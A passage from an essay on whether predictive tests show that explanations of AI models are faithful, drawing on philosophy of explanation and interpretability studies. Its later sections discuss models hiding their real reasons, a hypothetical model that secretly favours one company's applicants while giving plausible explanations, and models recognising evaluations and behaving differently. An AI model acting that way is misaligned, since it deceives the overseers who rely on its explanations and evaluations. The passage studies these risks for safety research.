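The evidence from larger models is uneven. Explanations that pass an intervention test and then fail on new inputs also occur outside toy models. Of the 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, most of them on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 93 failed to transfer in at least one direction. In a related case, the layers of gpt-oss-20b that controlled the model's verdicts on programs were poor at predicting whether those verdicts were right. The best evidence for internal patterns that predict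 a model's rule without helping to carry it out still comes from the bracket and question-forming models.

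## Does a successful forecast show that an explanation is true?

Some attention heads in the bracket models predict a rule that they work against, so a forecast can succeed even when the obvious causal story behind it is wrong. Why, then, judge explanations by forecasts at all? Mayne and colleagues give the usual argument, which has two premises:

1. A faithful explanation conveys the criteria by which the model decides.
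2. Someone who knows those criteria can better predict what the model will do on related inputs.

It follows that a faithful explanation improves prediction. But a researcher with a test score has to infer faithfulness from prediction. If both premises hold, an explanation that doesn't improve prediction must be unfaithful. One that does may still be unfaithful, because something other than faithfulness may have caused the improvement. Success can be evidence of faithfulness, as Lee and colleagues treat it, but it is weak evidence if many false explanations would have succeeded too.

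### True explanations that don't help

An explanation can be accurate without conveying any criteria. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked language models to black out the words that mattered for classifying a text, and counted the explanation as faithful if the model could no longer classify what was left. A model could pass by blacking out the whole text, which the researchers say would be faithful but not very useful to people. The models didn't do this in practice.

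More often, an explanation gives only some of the criteria. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) describe a car that overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. This may be true, but nobody could have predicted the accident from it without knowing more about the circumstances and the laws that connect them to the outcome. "Income decided it" has the same weakness if the bank's model uses a different cut-off for each level of debt. Even complete criteria may not be enough to predict the model's answer. For example, a simulator may be told that a model compares weights, but not what weight the model uses for a dollar bill.

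Knowing the criteria also doesn't guarantee better predictions. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, so untreated syphilis explains it. But Salmon notes in *The Second Decade (1958-67)* that only about 25% of untreated patients develop paresis. The best yes-or-no prediction for each of them is therefore "no paresis", which is also what someone who knew nothing about their syphilis would predict, so the explanation doesn't improve accuracy. It would improve the score only if the test asked for probabilities, because it raises the estimate from almost zero to 25%. Similarly, if a phrase in a prompt causes an error in a quarter of a model's responses, an explanation that correctly blames the phrase may have a simulatability gain of zero.

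The score also depends on the reader. People who saw all eight weights of the apartment-price model predicted it worse than people who saw none, although the weights described the model completely. And a reader who already expects a model to use certain criteria gains nothing from hearing that it does. A low score is therefore good evidence against an explanation only if the output was predictable, the reader could use a good explanation, and the reader still had something to learn about the model.

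### Barometers, shadows and postcodes

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and differ only in whether the event has already happened. In their account, an explanation is a deduction from general laws and particular conditions. For example, when someone puts a thermometer in hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. Anyone who knew these facts beforehand could have predicted the drop and the rise.

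They also required the statements in an explanation to be true, not just well supported by evidence. If new findings overturned a well-supported explanation, they would say it had never been correct, even though it had probably seemed correct. By this standard, successful forecasts can make it more likely that an explanation is true, but no number of them can guarantee it.

Salmon separates their view into two claims. The first is that every explanation could have served as a prediction, and the second is that every prediction could serve as an explanation. Paresis is a counterexample to the first, at least when the laws involved are statistical. Several well-known cases count against the second. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. Sailors could predict the tides from the moon long before Newton explained the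 connection. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow, the pole must be 10 metres tall, but the shadow doesn't explain its height.

Even an irrelevant factor can support perfect predictions. In another of Salmon's examples, a man takes his wife's birth-control pills and doesn't become pregnant. The rule that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant is true and will never give a wrong prediction. Someone can tell that the pills are irrelevant only by asking about men who don't take them, since they don't become pregnant either.

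Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, proposes that an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The barometer seems to pass this test, since if its reading had been higher, there would probably have been no storm. Woodward therefore considers only changes made by an *intervention*. To test whether X explains Y, an intervention has to meet three conditions, which are roughly:

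- The change in X comes entirely from the intervention.
- The intervention affects Y only through X.
- The intervention isn't correlated with other causes of Y.

Moving the barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions and does nothing to the storm, so the reading doesn't explain it.

The same distinction matters for predictive tests. If the bank's model uses postcode but an explanation wrongly names income, changing only the income on a form won't change the decision, just as moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather. Choosing another real applicant with a higher income doesn't isolate the effect of income, because that applicant probably also lives in a different postcode. A simulator that predicts decisions about real applicants from their income is relying on the correlation between income and postcode, as a forecaster relies on the correlation between a barometer's reading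 and the weather.

A successful forecast supports different conclusions depending on where the test inputs came from. If researchers change one thing at a time, as Karvonen and colleagues tried to do with the edits in CHIVE, success is evidence that the thing they changed affects the output, but not evidence about how the network computes that output. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit by defining an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation.

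Using more test inputs from the same source doesn't solve the problem. Woodward calls a generalisation *invariant* if it still holds when someone intervenes on the conditions it describes. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" isn't invariant, because putting a different kind of coin in the pocket doesn't turn it into a dime. He warns that a generalisation can correctly describe a wide range of systems without being invariant. Likewise, an explanation could correctly predict a million real loan decisions but fail when someone edits an application form.

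Invariance is also a matter of degree, as Woodward argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. An explanation of a model can therefore be useful even if it holds only for some inputs, as long as its users know which ones.

### Does truth matter if the forecasts are good?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* distinguishes two views of explanation. Realists hold that an explanation literally describes things that exist. On the other view, an explanation serves to organise what people observe, and the things it mentions need not exist. This view is close to *instrumentalism*, which holds that science aims to predict observations, not to uncover what lies behind them.

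Li and colleagues call their goal instrumentalist and cite the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem for the general position. They also cite Daniel Dennett among philosophers who apply similar ideas to the mind. On this view, talk of beliefs and desires may help predict what people do even if no such things exist inside them. A chess player can likewise predict a program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen, whether or not anything in the code corresponds to a want. Li and colleagues treat the bracket models' nesting structure the same way. They require only that it leave traces that let them predict which rule a model will follow.

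Li and colleagues add that interventions can mislead too. For example, editing genes with the tool CRISPR can activate a gene that suppresses tumours. The experiment then favours cells in which that gene's response is defective, which can distort the results of cancer research. They see no reason to expect that isolating a mechanism will be easier in a neural network.

This is a good argument against treating intervention as an infallible test, but the truth still matters. Someone who knows only that low barometer readings precede storms will expect a storm when they carry a barometer up a mountain and see the reading fall. They wouldn't expect one if they knew that the barometer measures air pressure, which is lower at high altitude. Even a person who cares only about forecasts has a reason to want the true explanation, because it can show when a correlation will stop holding.

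### A perfect forecast that explains nothing

Mayne and colleagues describe an explanation with a normalised simulatability gain (NSG) of 1 as perfectly faithful. If a model's outputs involve no randomness, a simulator could achieve this score by running a copy of the model's weights. Everything in the copy would also be true. But Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion weights, which would take about 250 years to read aloud at one per second, and a person who read them all would still not know why the model gave any particular answer.

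According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), some philosophers hold that an explanation of a mechanism gets better with every relevant detail, while others think leaving details out can improve it. Michael Strevens proposes removing everything that made no difference to whether the event happened. An explanation of why a window broke, for example, can leave out whatever affected only the pattern of the cracks.

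A copy of a model's weights can be used to predict everything the model would do, but only by running one input at a time, and it doesn't separate the factors that matter from those that don't. The copy would still be the best possible explanation under a predictive test, so the test needs a limit on what counts as an explanation, such as Pruthi and colleagues' rule that people must be able to read an explanation.

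### Why not just run the model?

Anyone with access to a model can run a new input and see what happens, so they may not need an explanation that predicts the result. Experiments are often cheap, too. A complete CHIVE investigation, with its series of edited prompts, costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues accept that doing well on their test isn't useful in itself.

The CHIVE paper defends its test as a proxy for questions that no such experiment can settle. For example, Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using interpretability tools to investigate whether a model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Nobody knows the right answer in these cases, so it is hard to decide how far to trust the tools. CHIVE tests tools on a similar question, why a model did something unusual, in cases where researchers can check the answer. Success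 would give researchers some reason to trust a tool on the harder questions, and failure is a reason to doubt it.

Editing the prompt to look less like a test may not settle the question about testing, because such an edit usually changes other things that could affect the response. Replacing an invented company with a real one, for instance, also brings in whatever the model knows about that company. In Woodward's terms, the edit affects the behaviour by more than one route.

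Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is only useful if the causes they can test by editing prompts resemble the ones people want interpretability tools to find. They are somewhat optimistic about this because many of their cases depend on how a model internally represents its input, such as its reading of an ambiguous sentence. The tools' failure to connect causes with behaviours is a strong reason to doubt that they can show whether a model behaved well *because* it recognised a test, but it may be a weaker reason to doubt that they can show whether the model recognised the test at all.

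### Which test suits which purpose?

Someone who wants to repair a model needs an explanation that passes an intervention test. Lee and colleagues list three common problems with the internal features that researchers propose to change. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours, the change may work on one input but not on a similar one, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour. Forecasts from unmodified inputs could easily miss all three problems.

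Repairs are easier when a model is designed for them. Lee and colleagues cite a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays by first detecting medical concepts. Its performance improved significantly when experts could correct those concepts. But deciding whether to make a repair can still depend on prediction. The translation neuron might respond either to doctors or to men, and an engineer can't tell whether to change it without testing which explanation predicts its activity on unfamiliar sentences.

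Someone who wants to rely on a model in new conditions needs forecasts tested on shifted inputs. Li and colleagues compare this with engineering tolerances, which show users where an instrument may fail. For this purpose, an internal pattern that plays no part in the model's decision could be good enough if someone has checked it under conditions like the new ones, while an intervention tested only on familiar inputs might not be.

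Concealed reasons are harder to detect, because the explanation won't mention them and the outputs may look normal. The most direct method is to guess what the reason might be, change that factor alone and see whether the output changes. Tests with planted cues work this way, but Mayne and colleagues argue that they become less informative as models improve, because the cues influence stronger models less often, which leaves no influence for an explanation to mention or omit. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

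Mayne and colleagues offer NSG partly as a remedy, because it can measure how informative an explanation is even when a model makes no obvious mistakes. However, NSG gives most weight to the reasons that decide most cases, so a concealed reason that matters only occasionally will hardly affect the score.

### Rare failures and motives to mislead

NSG is an average, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts 700 of 1,000 loan decisions without explanations and 800 with them, for an NSG of 33%. If the explanations conceal the model's real reason in 10 cases, and the simulator gets those wrong instead of right, NSG falls only to 30%, which is a smaller change than switching simulators can cause.

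Searching for misleading explanations at random doesn't rule them out either. If one explanation in every 1,000 is misleading, there is still about a 5% chance of checking 3,000 and finding none:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, a bank that makes a million decisions would give about a thousand misleading explanations. The calculation also assumes that future applications resemble the ones in the sample, which may not be true if applicants learn what makes approval more likely.

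A search that targets the factors with the most influence on a model's decisions won't always find more misleading explanations. In the breast cancer data, the degree of malignancy had the largest effect on the models' answers, but highly misleading explanations were no more common when it changed.

The models in these studies also had no clear motive to mislead, so the results may not carry over to a model that has one. Such a model wouldn't have to lie often. If it secretly approved every loan applicant who worked for a certain company, it could truthfully explain its other decisions by income and debts, and its explanations would still predict nearly everything it did.

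Another model's explanation helped simulators almost as much as the target model's own, so much of the benefit may come from generally plausible reasons. Such reasons are a poor guide to a model with an unusual hidden aim. A model might also explain itself more honestly when it recognises a test. In rare cases, Mayne and colleagues saw signs that models suspected they were being evaluated, and they warn that this could distort future results.
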